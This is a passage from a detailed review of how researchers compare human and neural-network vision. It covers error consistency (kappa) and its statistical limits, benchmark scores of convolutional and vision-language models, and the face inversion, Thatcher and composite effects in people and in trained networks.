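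*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein et al., 2025) gives a useful way to interpret κ. Suppose the second observer copies the first on a share *c* of the images and responds independently, with the same accuracy, on the rest. The two always agree on the copied images and agree at the expected rate *e* on the others, so the observed agreement is *c* + (1 − *c*)*e*. Putting this into the formula gives κ = *c*. In the example, the observers agree as often as they would if one had copied the other on 22% of the images.

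This reading holds when the accuracies are equal or when the observer being copied gets exactly half of the images right. Otherwise, κ depends on the mismatch in accuracy as well as on the copying. If one observer is 95% accurate and the other 70%, the expected agreement is again 0.68. Even if the weaker observer misses every image that the stronger one misses, their agreement is only 0.75, because the weaker one also misses another 25% of the images. So κ can't exceed 0.22. If only one observer makes errors, κ is 0, and if neither does, κ is undefined.

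Small samples are another problem. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2. They recommend using at least 1,000 images that are difficult enough to keep accuracy near 75%. The 2025 face-matching study, *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used only 84 pairs of photographs. Someone who judges 90% of the pairs correctly makes about eight errors, which is too few to compare reliably with the network's errors.

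### Scores from 2020 to 2026

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues used κ, a social-science measure of agreement between raters, to compare the errors of people and neural networks. Ten people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and sorted them into 16 categories, such as "car" and "chair". The pictures were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 images that combined one object's outline with another's texture. Sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. The networks' errors agreed with one another even more than people's did. But agreement between people and networks was close to zero for the line drawings and the images with conflicting textures, and networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were no closer to people. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its supporters considered the best model of the primate visual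 system, behaved much like an ordinary network.

Differences in accuracy explain some of the gap. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, which by itself limits κ between them to about 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes the low human–network values partly to differences in accuracy, and adds that biased decisions inflated the high values between networks. In its own analysis, which used recordings from monkeys' brains, average κ was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between monkeys and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. The networks still agreed more with one another than with the monkeys, but only slightly more than the monkeys agreed with one another.

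In 2021, a larger study by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of altered image, including noisy pictures, sketches and silhouettes. Usually four to six people saw each kind, again for 200 milliseconds. People agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them, even the best one, a version of CLIP. When Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for these data, the gap between people and networks remained, but the ranking of the networks was uncertain because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. In Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain, any of the top ten could have been second-best on this measure.

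The images and human answers from 2021 are now a standard benchmark, on which people's average κ with one another is 0.43. In 2023, Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures, set a record for machines with 0.31. Some researchers took this as a sign that learning to generate images makes a system see more like a person. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the pictures before a CLIP model classified them, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.37 without any retraining.

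This illustrates Firestone's first recommendation. People who see a picture for only 200 milliseconds can't take in its finest detail, and Wolff and colleagues found that the best amount of blur roughly matches this limit. When they instead filtered the images according to measurements of human sensitivity, the score was 0.365. But blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to the human average of 72%, and a closer match in accuracy can raise κ by itself. A six-point gap would still allow a κ of up to about 0.84, so it can't explain a score of 0.28, although the gap may be larger for particular distortions. Either way, much of the apparent difference between people and the model came from the size of the picture.

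In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 80 of the silhouettes to 45 models, including recent vision-language models, and compared their errors with those of the original ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the average person, but only four agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
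| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor Claude Opus 4.8 named 62 and 63 of the 80 silhouettes correctly, yet their values of κ differ by 0.2. With so few images, some of that difference may be noise. Athreya and Malladi interpret the top scores as matching people, not surpassing them, because κ between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The conditions also differed, since people saw each silhouette for a fifth of a second and the models had no such limit. Still, the result is enough to reject the claim that no machine makes errors on the same images as people, although that claim was a fair summary of the evidence in 2020.

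### What the number leaves out

κ can be high because some images are hard for everyone. Suppose that two observers each judge 50 sharp pictures and 50 blurred ones. Each names all the sharp pictures and 30 of the blurred ones correctly, and their errors on the blurred pictures are independent. They agree on the 50 sharp pictures and on about 26 of the blurred ones. Both are 80% accurate, so κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.25. This is higher than in the earlier example, although the observers share only a difficulty with blur. The 2021 benchmark reduces this problem by calculating κ separately for each type and strength of distortion before averaging.

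A shared response bias has the same effect. Suppose two observers both call every generated portrait "generated", and each misjudges 20 of the 50 real ones at random. κ is again 0.25, although the observers may share only a tendency to answer "generated" and rely on different cues.

The measure also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes the silhouette of a bear for a dog and a network mistakes it for an oven, κ counts this as agreement. Even identical wrong answers could come from different procedures, just as Quicksort and Mergesort produce the same sorted list through different steps.

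Low values of κ are also hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a κ of zero means that two observers use different strategies, but this follows only if the errors come from the strategies. People who have plenty of time make few errors, and many of those are lapses of attention or slips of the finger, so even two people who process images in the same way could have a κ near zero. This is one reason why Wolff and colleagues showed images only briefly, despite Ollikka and colleagues' evidence that people recognise objects much better when they can look for longer.

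## Inverted faces in people and in networks

Error consistency shows whether two observers find the same images hard, but not why. Researchers can learn more by changing an image in one known way and measuring how far accuracy falls. Turning a photograph upside down is among the simplest changes, because it moves the pixels without removing any. People remember most objects only slightly less well upside down than upright, but their memory for faces drops much more, which is called the face inversion effect. Psychologists have long treated this effect as a sign that people encode faces in a special way, and several networks show it too.

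### The effect in people

In *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, Yin (1969) gave 26 people a memory test with four kinds of picture: photographs of men's faces, photographs of houses, silhouettes of aeroplanes and cartoon stick figures in motion. In each round, people looked at 40 pictures from two of these kinds for three seconds each, then picked the picture they had seen before from each of 24 pairs. The pictures were upright in half of the rounds and upside down in the other half. Each round used the same orientation for study and test, so nobody had to mentally rotate a remembered picture. The percentages below come from Yin's average error counts, and guessing would give 50%.

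| Pictures | Upright | Inverted | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 92.6% | 63.8% | 29 |
| Houses | 81.4% | 71.5% | 10 |
| Stick figures | 80.4% | 72.8% | 8 |
| Aeroplanes | 69.6% | 67.9% | 2 |

Faces were the easiest pictures when upright and the hardest when inverted. People who did well on the other inverted pictures tended to do well on the upright ones, but, oddly, those who did best on inverted faces did worse than the rest on upright faces. Yin concluded that two factors were involved, a general one that affects anything people usually see one way up and a special one that affects only faces.

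### Scoring the effect

The simplest score subtracts the drop in accuracy from inverting objects from the drop from inverting faces. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for faces and from 90% to 80% for objects, the drops are 30 and 10 points, so the score is 20 points. For Yin's faces and houses, it is about 19 points.

This subtraction can mislead when scores lie near either end of the scale. Accuracy for Yin's aeroplanes started at 70%, so it could fall only about 20 points before people were guessing, while accuracy for faces could fall 43. This floor effect may account for some of the difference between those two rows of the table.

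Ceiling effects are less obvious. Psychologists often convert accuracy into a quantity called *d*′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well an observer can tell old pictures from new ones, in units of the random variation in the observer's impressions. In a two-choice test:

proportion correct = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that inversion lowers *d*′ by exactly 1 for faces and for objects alike. If faces start at 2, accuracy falls from 92% to 76%. If objects start at 3.5, it falls from 99% to 96%. The subtraction then gives a disproportionate cost of 13 points, although inversion did the same damage to both.

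Yin also worried that inversion might do most harm to whatever is easiest upright, which had been faces. To test this, he had 23 men study line drawings of faces and of faceless figures in period costume. Upright faces were harder than upright costumes, at 85% against 95%, yet inversion lowered the score for faces to 70% and the score for costumes only to 91%. But the costumes were close to the ceiling, which would have hidden part of their loss. Converting the average scores to *d*′ gives a loss of about 0.72 for faces and 0.36 for costumes. By this measure the loss for faces is twice as large, whereas in percentage points it is more than four times as large.

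### Parts, spacing and wholes

Psychologists have offered three main accounts of what inversion disrupts. On the featural account, inversion makes individual features, such as the shape of the nose, harder to encode. On the configural account, it mainly disrupts the encoding of spatial relations among the parts, such as the distance between the eyes. On the holistic account, people perceive the parts of an upright face together, so that one part changes how another looks, but must perceive the parts of an inverted face separately.

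Yin's participants gave an early hint in favour of the holistic account. They said they remembered most pictures by looking for a distinguishing feature, but remembered faces by forming a general impression. None reported being able to form such an impression of an inverted face. But people don't always know how they perform a task, so later researchers looked for evidence in ratings and errors.

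One approach is to alter a face's parts or their spacing and then rotate the face gradually. In *Revisiting the Perception of Upside-Down Faces*, participants rated how bizarre such faces looked on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings for faces with whitened eyes and blackened teeth rose steadily as the faces turned from upright to inverted, while ratings for faces with displaced or flipped eyes and mouths changed abruptly between 90° and 120°. The abrupt change suggests that people switch from one kind of processing to another. *Why does picture-plane inversion sometimes dissociate perception of features and spacing* (2009) adds that people remember a face part much better when they see it in the whole face they studied than when they see it alone, but only if the face is upright.

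These findings support the qualitative side of a dispute that Xu and Tanaka (2013) describe. The quantitative side holds that people process inverted faces in the same way as upright ones, only less efficiently.

Sekuler, Gaspar and colleagues (2004), in *Inversion Leads to Quantitative, Not Qualitative, Changes in Face Processing*, argued for the quantitative side by mapping which parts of a face people use. On each trial, an observer saw one of two faces for half a second, covered in random visual noise, and chose which face it was. By chance, the noise sometimes made one face look more like the other. Averaging the noise over 10,000 trials per condition showed which pixels influenced the observer's choice. To avoid ceiling and floor effects, they adjusted the contrast of the faces until accuracy was about 71% and compared the contrast that people needed.

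People needed 53% more contrast for inverted faces than for upright ones, but the pixels that influenced their responses were in nearly the same place. About 75% of these pixels lay around the eyes and eyebrows for upright faces and about 77% for inverted ones, although this region made up only an eighth of the picture. People used the region better when the faces were upright. The researchers compared each person's map of influential pixels with that of an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of every pixel, and the correlation was 1.72 times higher for upright faces.

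The experiment had only seven observers, each of whom saw the same two faces thousands of times. The faces in each pair also differed most around the eyes and eyebrows, so the task rewarded people for looking there whether the faces were upright or inverted. Someone could perceive the eyes, the eyebrows and the distances between them together in an upright face but one by one in an inverted face, and still produce two maps that cover the same pixels. Rossion (2008), in *Picture-plane inversion leads to qualitative changes of face perception*, therefore denies that such maps are evidence against a qualitative change. In his view, inversion disrupts holistic perception, and the perception of spacing suffers most because judging a distance requires perceiving at least two features at once. Sekuler and colleagues left open whether their approach could explain other classic effects, such as the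 Thatcher effect.

### Faces or expertise

Researchers also dispute whether the inversion effect is specific to faces or comes from expertise. Adults have seen thousands of faces and can tell them apart, but few people can do this with houses. In *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special*, Diamond and Carey (1986) tested whether people with comparable expertise in another category would show the same drop in recognition when images from that category were inverted.

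Diamond and Carey began by distinguishing two kinds of spatial relation. All faces share one layout, with two eyes above a nose above a mouth. Individual faces differ in small variations within that layout, which they call second-order relations. Landscapes have no shared layout, so a person can tell them apart by cruder relations, such as how far a rock is from a tree. When 16 students took Yin's memory test with faces and landscapes that were about equally easy to recognize upright, inversion reduced accuracy from 90% to 71% for faces and from 88% to 79% for landscapes. Relying on spatial relations therefore isn't enough to make recognition of a category as vulnerable to inversion as face recognition is.

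Dogs of one breed share a layout, and dog-show judges can tell them apart. In a first attempt with setters, terriers and poodles, experts lost 12 points on inverted dogs, but the difference between them and novices was not statistically significant. The breeds were a poor match for these experts, since 11 of the 16 specialised in only one of the three and the other five in none. Diamond and Carey then recruited 16 specialists in sporting dogs, who had worked with dogs for 31 years on average, and tested them on Irish setters and cocker spaniels. The 32 novices were students, half of whom saw the dogs in shorter series to bring their scores on upright dogs closer to the experts'.

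| Observers and pictures | Upright | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, faces | 88% | 65% |
| Experts, dogs | 81% | 59% |
| Novices, dogs, shorter series | 79% | 81% |
| Novices, dogs, same series as experts | 73% | 71% |

Experts lost 22 points when the dogs were inverted, about as many as everyone lost on faces, while the novices lost almost nothing. The upright scores matter just as much for comparing people with classifiers, because the experts and the novices with shorter series were almost equally accurate on upright dogs, and only inversion showed that they relied on different things. Diamond and Carey suggest that novices noticed incidental details, such as a tuft of hair or the angle of a leg, which look much the same either way up.

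Researchers concluded that inversion has a large effect when the members of a category share a layout, second-order relations distinguish them, and the observer has the expertise to use those relations. The development of face recognition fits this pattern, since the effect for faces grows over roughly the first ten years of life.

Other evidence supports a face-specific mechanism. Yin found that some patients with damage to the right side of the brain were worse than other people at recognising upright faces but not inverted faces or houses. But Diamond and Carey point to patients who lost the ability to recognise faces and could also no longer tell individual cows apart or identify species of birds. Later studies of experts have also had mixed results. Most of those that tested experts on kinds of car or bird, rather than on individuals, still found a larger inversion effect for faces.

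Even brief practice can produce some inversion effect. Husk, Bennett and Sekuler, in *Inverting houses and textures*, trained people to identify either houses or abstract textures. Neither group showed an inversion effect at the start, but both did after five days. The effect was larger for textures, which have no eyes, noses or familiar layout. Husk and colleagues conclude that the size of an inversion effect is not a reliable index of face-specific processing.

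### Networks trained on faces, objects and birds

Researchers choose every image a network is trained on, so they can separate influences that occur together in a human life. For example, they can train a network on objects but no faces, whereas nobody can raise a child that way. An early model, described in *A specialized face-processing network* (2015), had a clear inversion effect in its layer of face-specific units and a weak effect or none in the preceding layer. Later studies used standard convolutional networks and varied the training.

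In *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022) started with VGG-Face, which has the same design as VGG-16 but was trained to identify 2,622 people. They retrained only its last layer, using 75 upright pictures of each of 30 new people and 30 individual cups. The network correctly identified about 68% of new upright pictures, compared with less than 2% expected from guessing. They then tested it on 1,500 pictures each of upright faces, inverted faces, upright cups and inverted cups.

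Inversion reduced the network's accuracy much more for faces than for cups. The network also classified 83% of the inverted faces as cups, but no upright faces. In the first of the final three layers, the average correlation between activations for inverted faces and for cups was 0.66, while the correlation between inverted and upright faces was close to zero. Tian and colleagues interpret this as support for the theory that people process inverted faces with the brain's general mechanisms for processing objects.

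The disproportionate effect of inversion on faces depended on what the network had learned, and it appeared with both network designs, VGG-16 and the older AlexNet. Versions trained on ImageNet objects did not show the effect after the same retraining of the last layer, but a version of AlexNet that had learned to identify faces did.

VGG-Face's inversion effect resembles people's more than its errors do. People have no trouble seeing that an upside-down face is a face. When Diamond and Carey asked students whether upright and inverted faces had features such as a beard or glasses, the students made errors on only 2% of the faces. People struggle to tell whose face it is, whereas VGG-Face usually failed to classify the picture as a face at all. It had not been trained to distinguish one object from another until the retraining, and the correlation among its responses to different cups was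 0.94. Perhaps it encoded inverted faces "as objects" only in the sense that it responded in much the same way to anything that wasn't an upright face.

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, added a stricter control. An object-trained network has usually had little training on faces, which might be the only reason it lacks the inversion effect. They therefore trained one network to classify objects and detect faces, with as much exposure to faces as the network trained to tell people apart. Only the second network showed the effect. A network trained to distinguish cars did worse on inverted cars than on upright ones. When the researchers trained a network on upside-down faces, the effect reversed, and the network did worse on upright faces.

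*Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption*, by Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham, uses birds to help separate the kind of object from the level at which the network has to classify it. They first trained VGG-16 on 500 categories of inanimate object. They then trained four copies of the network further, one each to classify kinds of object, species of bird, individual people and individual birds. Each copy had 30 classes and 100 pictures per class. They used the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two pictures to test how well each copy separated pairs of the same class from pairs of different classes. The pictures in a pair were either both upright or both inverted.

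Each network did worse on inverted pictures only for the kind it specialised in, although for objects the drop was just short of statistical significance. The drop was large for individual faces and individual birds, with no significant difference between the two, and much smaller for kinds of object and species of bird. The pattern was the same when the networks were trained on more classes, up to 260 for species and 1,000 for faces and objects. Yovel and colleagues infer that the level of classification matters more than the amount of experience. This would explain why experts on individual dogs show a drop as large as the one for faces, while experts on kinds of car or bird usually don't.

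Yovel and colleagues also question an inference that both sides of the expertise dispute had accepted, that equally large inversion effects for faces and birds would indicate a single mechanism. Their face network and bird network were separate systems with equally large effects, and neither showed the effect for the other's pictures, so the inference is invalid. This doesn't show that people have separate mechanisms, because the researchers separated the networks themselves by training each copy on only one kind of picture. They accept that human experts may still use a general process.

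One later study seems to contradict the finding that training on individual faces is necessary. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained to recognize objects in ImageNet pictures with every human face blurred out, and retrained only the last layer to sort pictures into "face" and "object". Inverting new faces reduced accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, whereas inverting objects made no difference or slightly improved it. In a second experiment, they trained the same five designs on a smaller set of pictures without people or animals. Inverting faces still reduced accuracy in four of them, by 6 to 18 points.

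But these experiments tested whether the network could tell faces from objects, while the human effect concerns recognising whose face it is. A network can succeed at this task by answering "face" when it finds the pattern of an upright face and "object" otherwise. Inversion could then hurt only faces, because a chair has no such pattern to lose. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues retrained the last layer to recognise 1,000 people, and they conclude that identity recognition can also emerge from object training. If so, the last layer learned to tell people apart even though the earlier layers did not, so the result challenges Dobs and colleagues less than it first appears to.

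All these networks are convolutional, and *The Performance of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also reviews only convolutional networks. A vision transformer trained on the same photographs would also have learned mostly from upright faces, so it could well show the effect. But results from convolutional networks cannot establish how large the effect would be in a transformer or what would cause it.

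### From a shared effect to a shared mechanism

Suppose that a classifier identifies people only by the shade of a small patch near the top of the picture, where the eyebrows usually are, and identifies cups only by their average colour. Turning a face upside down puts the chin in that patch, so accuracy falls to chance, while turning a cup upside down leaves its average colour unchanged. This classifier has a large face inversion effect, even though it doesn't encode the spacing between parts or perceive anything as a whole. Any system that learned to distinguish upright faces by what appears at each location is likely to do worse when the faces are inverted.

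The effect is therefore weak evidence that a face-trained network represents faces as people do. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the face-trained networks that encode faces as people do would show the effect, and so would 80% of those that encode them differently. Someone who initially considers the two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability of a human-like encoding only from 50% to 54% after finding the effect. Not finding it would be more informative and would lower the probability to 20%.

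Defenders of the comparison can reply that experience may produce the effect in people as training does in networks. Yovel and colleagues cite evidence that infants spend a quarter of their waking time in the first year looking at faces seen from the front. The late growth of the effect in childhood, the dog experts and Husk and colleagues' five days of practice all suggest that learning matters in people too. Training would then explain the effect in both people and networks, so its role in networks would be no objection to the comparison. Dobs and colleagues draw this conclusion, arguing that the effect reflects optimisation for recognising faces.

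This reply is a strong explanation of why people have the effect, but the same cause can produce different encodings in people and networks. In Marr's terms, people and the network may solve the same computational-level problem with different algorithms. The human effect may also have causes that standard networks lack. For example, Gahl, Yuan and colleagues look for an explanation in how the visual field maps onto the first visual area of the cortex (*The face inversion effect and the anatomical mapping from the visual field*).

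In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) set a more demanding standard, which requires a network and a person to rely on equivalent features of the image. They used computer-generated faces, whose shape and texture a researcher can control. People rated how much each face resembled four familiar people, and the researchers compared these ratings with the activations of five networks.

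The inversion test could become more demanding in a similar way. People's ratings of faces with distorted spacing change abruptly between 90° and 120° of rotation, but their ratings of faces with distorted parts do not. A researcher could rotate the same faces by the same steps and measure how far the distortions move a network's embeddings. Nothing would lead the eyebrow-patch classifier to reproduce the human curves, so a match would be much better evidence of human-like representation than a drop in accuracy at 180°. The training images would need to be chosen carefully, because Yovel and colleagues trained their networks on pictures tilted by up to 40° in either direction, which could itself change the shape of the curve.

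## Faces with altered parts and spacing

Turning a face upside down moves every part, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which aspect of the face an observer relied on. Psychologists have therefore also made more selective changes, such as flipping only the eyes and mouth, joining half of one person's face to half of another's, or moving the mouth towards the chin. Several researchers have since tested networks on the same kinds of pictures.

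### Three effects in people

In 1980, the psychologist Peter Thompson turned only the eyes and mouth upside down in a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. The altered face looks grotesque when upright but nearly normal when the whole photograph is upside down, which is called the Thatcher effect.

Young, Hellawell and Hay reported the composite effect in 1987. They joined the top half of one celebrity's face to the bottom half of another's and asked people to name the person in one half. People were slower and less accurate when the halves lined up to form a face than when one half was shifted to the side. The half they had to name was the same in both cases, so people seem to fuse aligned halves into a new face and have trouble perceiving either half alone. Alignment makes little difference when the faces are upside down. In a version with strangers' faces, two identical top halves look different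 when they sit above different bottom halves. Young and colleagues called the effect "configural", but *Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception* classes it as holistic, because a new bottom half changes both the parts of the face and the distances between them.

The third effect, already mentioned, is that people recognise a face part better within an upright whole face than alone. Psychologists call this the part-whole effect, and *Understanding of facial features in face perception* (2024) cites a 1993 study by Tanaka and Farah for it.

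There is only poor evidence that the composite, part-whole and inversion effects measure the same thing, though psychologists often treat them as if they do. *The composite effect reveals that human (but not other primate) faces* (Sulikowski, Favelle and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Rezlescu and colleagues in which people with a larger inversion effect tended to have a larger part-whole effect, but neither effect was correlated with the composite effect. In Sulikowski and colleagues' own experiments, inversion impaired people's matching of other primates' faces about as much as their matching of human faces, but only human faces produced a composite effect. A network that shows one of these effects therefore may not have the mechanisms that produce the others.

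### The Thatcher effect as a comparison of distances

A network can't call a face grotesque, but a researcher can measure how far apart it places two pictures. Jacob and colleagues restated the Thatcher effect in these terms. If the effect comes from how people encode faces, then a normal face and its altered version should be further apart in their encoding when both are upright than when both are upside down. The researchers measured this with a Thatcher index:

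Thatcher index = (*d*_upright − *d*_inverted) / (*d*_upright + *d*_inverted)

where each *d* is the distance between the embeddings of the normal and the altered face. If the distance is 10 for the upright pair and 6 for the inverted pair, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. The index can range from −1 to 1, and it is zero for a system that simply stores the brightness of every pixel, because rotating both pictures moves the differences between them without changing their size. For people, Jacob and colleagues calculated a positive index from an earlier study's similarity ratings of a different set of faces.

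The test used three networks with the VGG-16 design and 20 greyscale photographs of Indian faces. The network with random weights showed no effect. In VGG-Face, which was trained on faces, the index rose steadily across layers and stayed high in the final ones. In the network trained on ImageNet objects, the index was positive in some later convolutional layers and the first fully connected layers, but slightly negative in the last two layers.

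Whether the object-trained VGG-16 shows the Thatcher effect depends on which layer is used to judge it. Jacob and colleagues counted a network as showing a phenomenon only if its last fully connected layer did, because the network's answer depends on that layer. Their abstract lists the Thatcher effect among the phenomena that appear after object training, but by this rule VGG-16 does not show it. Of the four other object-trained networks they tested, only GoogLeNet does.

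A network can have a high Thatcher index without perceiving a face as a whole. One example is the classifier from the discussion of inversion, which identifies people by the shade of a small patch where the eyebrows usually are. If flipping the eyes also moves the eyebrows, the flip changes the patch in an upright face. In an inverted face, the patch contains the chin, which the flip doesn't change, so *d*_inverted is zero and the index is 1, the highest possible value.

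Jacob and colleagues tested a dozen other phenomena from psychology and neuroscience in the same way, mostly by comparing distances. The table gives the results for VGG-16.

| Phenomenon in people or monkeys | Random weights | Trained on objects |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right mirror images are more alike than top–bottom ones | no | yes |
| Objects are harder to recognise in an unlikely setting | no | yes |
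| The response to several objects is the average of the responses to each | no | yes |
| Differences in line length count in proportion to the lengths (Weber's law) | no | yes |
| Cells selective for a few shapes are also selective for a few textures | yes | yes |
| Some cells respond to the relative size of two parts | yes | yes |
| An overall shape stands out more than the small shapes it consists of | yes | no |
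| A pattern is encoded separately from the curve of the surface it lies on | no | no |
| A difference in 3D shape stands out more than the same difference in flat lines | no | no |
| A partly hidden shape resembles the complete shape | no | no |
| Changing which of two shapes is in front makes little difference | no | no |
| An object cut at a natural joint resembles the whole more than one cut elsewhere | no | no |

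The four other object-trained networks gave the same results as trained VGG-16 on all 12 of these. Object training therefore produced some human-like patterns but not others, and it removed one that the untrained network already had, the advantage for overall shape. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the missing patterns might appear if a network also had to judge 3D shape or recognise parts.

Some of the matches are weaker than a "yes" suggests. An unlikely setting lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 27 percentage points but people's by only 13 or 14, so the network depends on context about twice as much. A score can also match for a trivial reason. The random network scored perfectly on the test of responses to several objects because it responded to everything in nearly the same way. Its responses to any two natural images had an average correlation of 0.98, so it responded to two objects together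 much as it responded to either one alone. Because the researchers had checked more than the score, they could count this result as a "no".

### Changing the spacing and changing the features

Flipping the eyes and mouth changes both the parts of a face and how they fit together, so the Thatcher effect doesn't separate the two. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) altered them independently in photographs of 48 women. To change the spacing, they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or moved the mouth up or down. To change the features, they replaced the eyes or the mouth with those of another woman. They then made 192 pairs of contrasting versions of the same face, such as one with close-set eyes and one with wide-set eyes, or two with mouths from different women.

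Two face recognition networks with different designs encoded each picture as a list of 512 numbers. In both networks, the cosine distance between opposite versions was larger when the spacing changed than when the features changed. Moving the mouth had a larger effect than moving the eyes, but it made little difference which feature the researchers replaced. Across individual pairs, the two networks' distances were strongly correlated (0.92).

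Strehle and colleagues adjusted the spacing by eye until the difference was just noticeable, so the spacing changes might have altered the images more than feature changes, such as a new mouth, did. To check, they calculated the same distances from the raw pixels. The spacing changes did alter the pixels more, but only slightly. The distances for spacing were much larger in the embeddings than in the pixels, while those for features were about the same in both. The researchers conclude that the networks amplify information about spacing, perhaps because it helps to distinguish similar faces.

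The growing gap between the distances for spacing changes and feature changes is better evidence than either distance alone, because cosine distances between lists of pixels and between embeddings have no common scale. The gap shows that these networks encode spacing, which the eyebrow-patch classifier doesn't. It is weaker evidence that they weight spacing as people do. The study collected no human judgments of the altered faces, and earlier studies that Strehle and colleagues cite found that people's sensitivity to spacing and to features differed only when faces were upside down. If people notice both kinds of change about equally in upright faces, networks that respond much more to spacing differ from people.

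### Composite faces

Researchers have tested networks for the composite effect less often. The effect did appear in two older models designed to resemble the primate visual system. The model in *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* showed it only in its last layer. Tan and Poggio (2016), in *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing*, obtained the composite, inversion and part-whole effects by varying a single property, roughly how much of a face each unit responds to. So one cause could produce all three effects. But if people differed mainly in that property, those with a large composite effect should also tend to have a large inversion effect, and Rezlescu and colleagues found no such correlation.

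Akbari and Dobs (2025) reported a more recent test, using ordinary convolutional networks, in a short conference paper, *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns*. They first tested 29 people. Each person saw a composite for 200 milliseconds, then noise, then a second composite, and judged whether the two top halves were the same. The composites were either faces or abstract line patterns, and people showed a composite effect of about the same size for both.

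The researchers then gave these pictures to three VGG-16 networks, one trained on objects, one trained to identify people and one untrained. They measured the composite effect as the drop in similarity between the embeddings of two composites when the halves were aligned rather than misaligned. For faces, only the face-trained network showed the effect, which was strongest in its later layers and was disrupted when the faces were upside down. For line patterns, both trained networks showed the effect in earlier layers, whether the patterns were upright or upside down. Akbari and Dobs infer that the networks process faces and line patterns holistically by different mechanisms, and conjecture that the human brain does too.

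A network that never combines the top and bottom halves of a face could also produce the result with faces. If it encodes the halves separately, and encodes a mouth well only where mouths usually appear, it will encode the difference between two bottom halves when they are aligned with the top halves, but will barely encode it when they are off to the side. The composites will therefore be less similar when the halves are aligned. Such a network would show a composite effect and lose it when the faces are inverted.

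People in these experiments try to ignore the bottom half of the face and can't, but the networks weren't given that task. A closer comparison would be to train a classifier on a network's embeddings to identify only the top half, then count how many more mistakes it makes when the bottom half of another person's face is aligned underneath.

### From the average effect to individual faces

The Thatcher index and the composite effect are averages over many pictures, and a model can match the human average for many reasons. People find some altered faces much more disturbing than others. Ranking the faces in the same order as people do is a harder test, because the model has to match many separate judgments instead of one average difference.

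*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) ran such a test on 16 image generators and 9 video generators. These models learn from pictures mixed with random noise. They predict either the noise or the clean picture, and the error of that prediction is called the loss. The loss tends to be lower for pictures that fit the patterns in the training data, so it can serve as a rough measure of how plausible a picture is under the model. It is a single number for each picture, not an embedding, but researchers who turn an image generator into a classifier use the same kind of error to choose between labels.

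The loss for a single picture is a poor guide to how natural the picture looks, because it depends heavily on how much detail there is. In one of Fukiage's checks, deleting an object's shadow made a scene physically impossible but lowered the loss, since the new scene was simpler. Fukiage therefore rearranged what was already in each picture and subtracted the two losses:

paired loss difference = loss(altered picture) − loss(original picture)

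If a busy background adds 0.05 to both losses, the 0.05 cancels out. Both pictures received the same noise. Fukiage averaged the loss over 20 patterns of noise at each of 100 noise levels, or 50 for the video models.

The pictures included 140 faces, shown with and without flipped eyes and mouth, both upright and inverted, which gave 280 pairs. In the final data, 143 people rated single pictures from 1 ("very unnatural") to 5 ("natural"), with about 36 ratings per picture. The human counterpart of the loss difference is the drop in average rating when the eyes and mouth were flipped. To put losses and ratings on one scale, Fukiage divided each set of differences by its standard deviation across all 280 pairs. The last column applies Jacob and colleagues' formula to these averages.

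| Observer | Effect of flipping, upright faces | Effect of flipping, inverted faces | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.73 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| Five generators closest to people, median | 2.44 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| All 25 generators, median | 2.24 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

On average, then, the generators show a Thatcher effect of nearly human size. Fukiage also compared the loss differences with the drops in people's ratings across the 280 individual pairs. The correlation had a median of 0.747 across the 25 models and was 0.841 for the best model.

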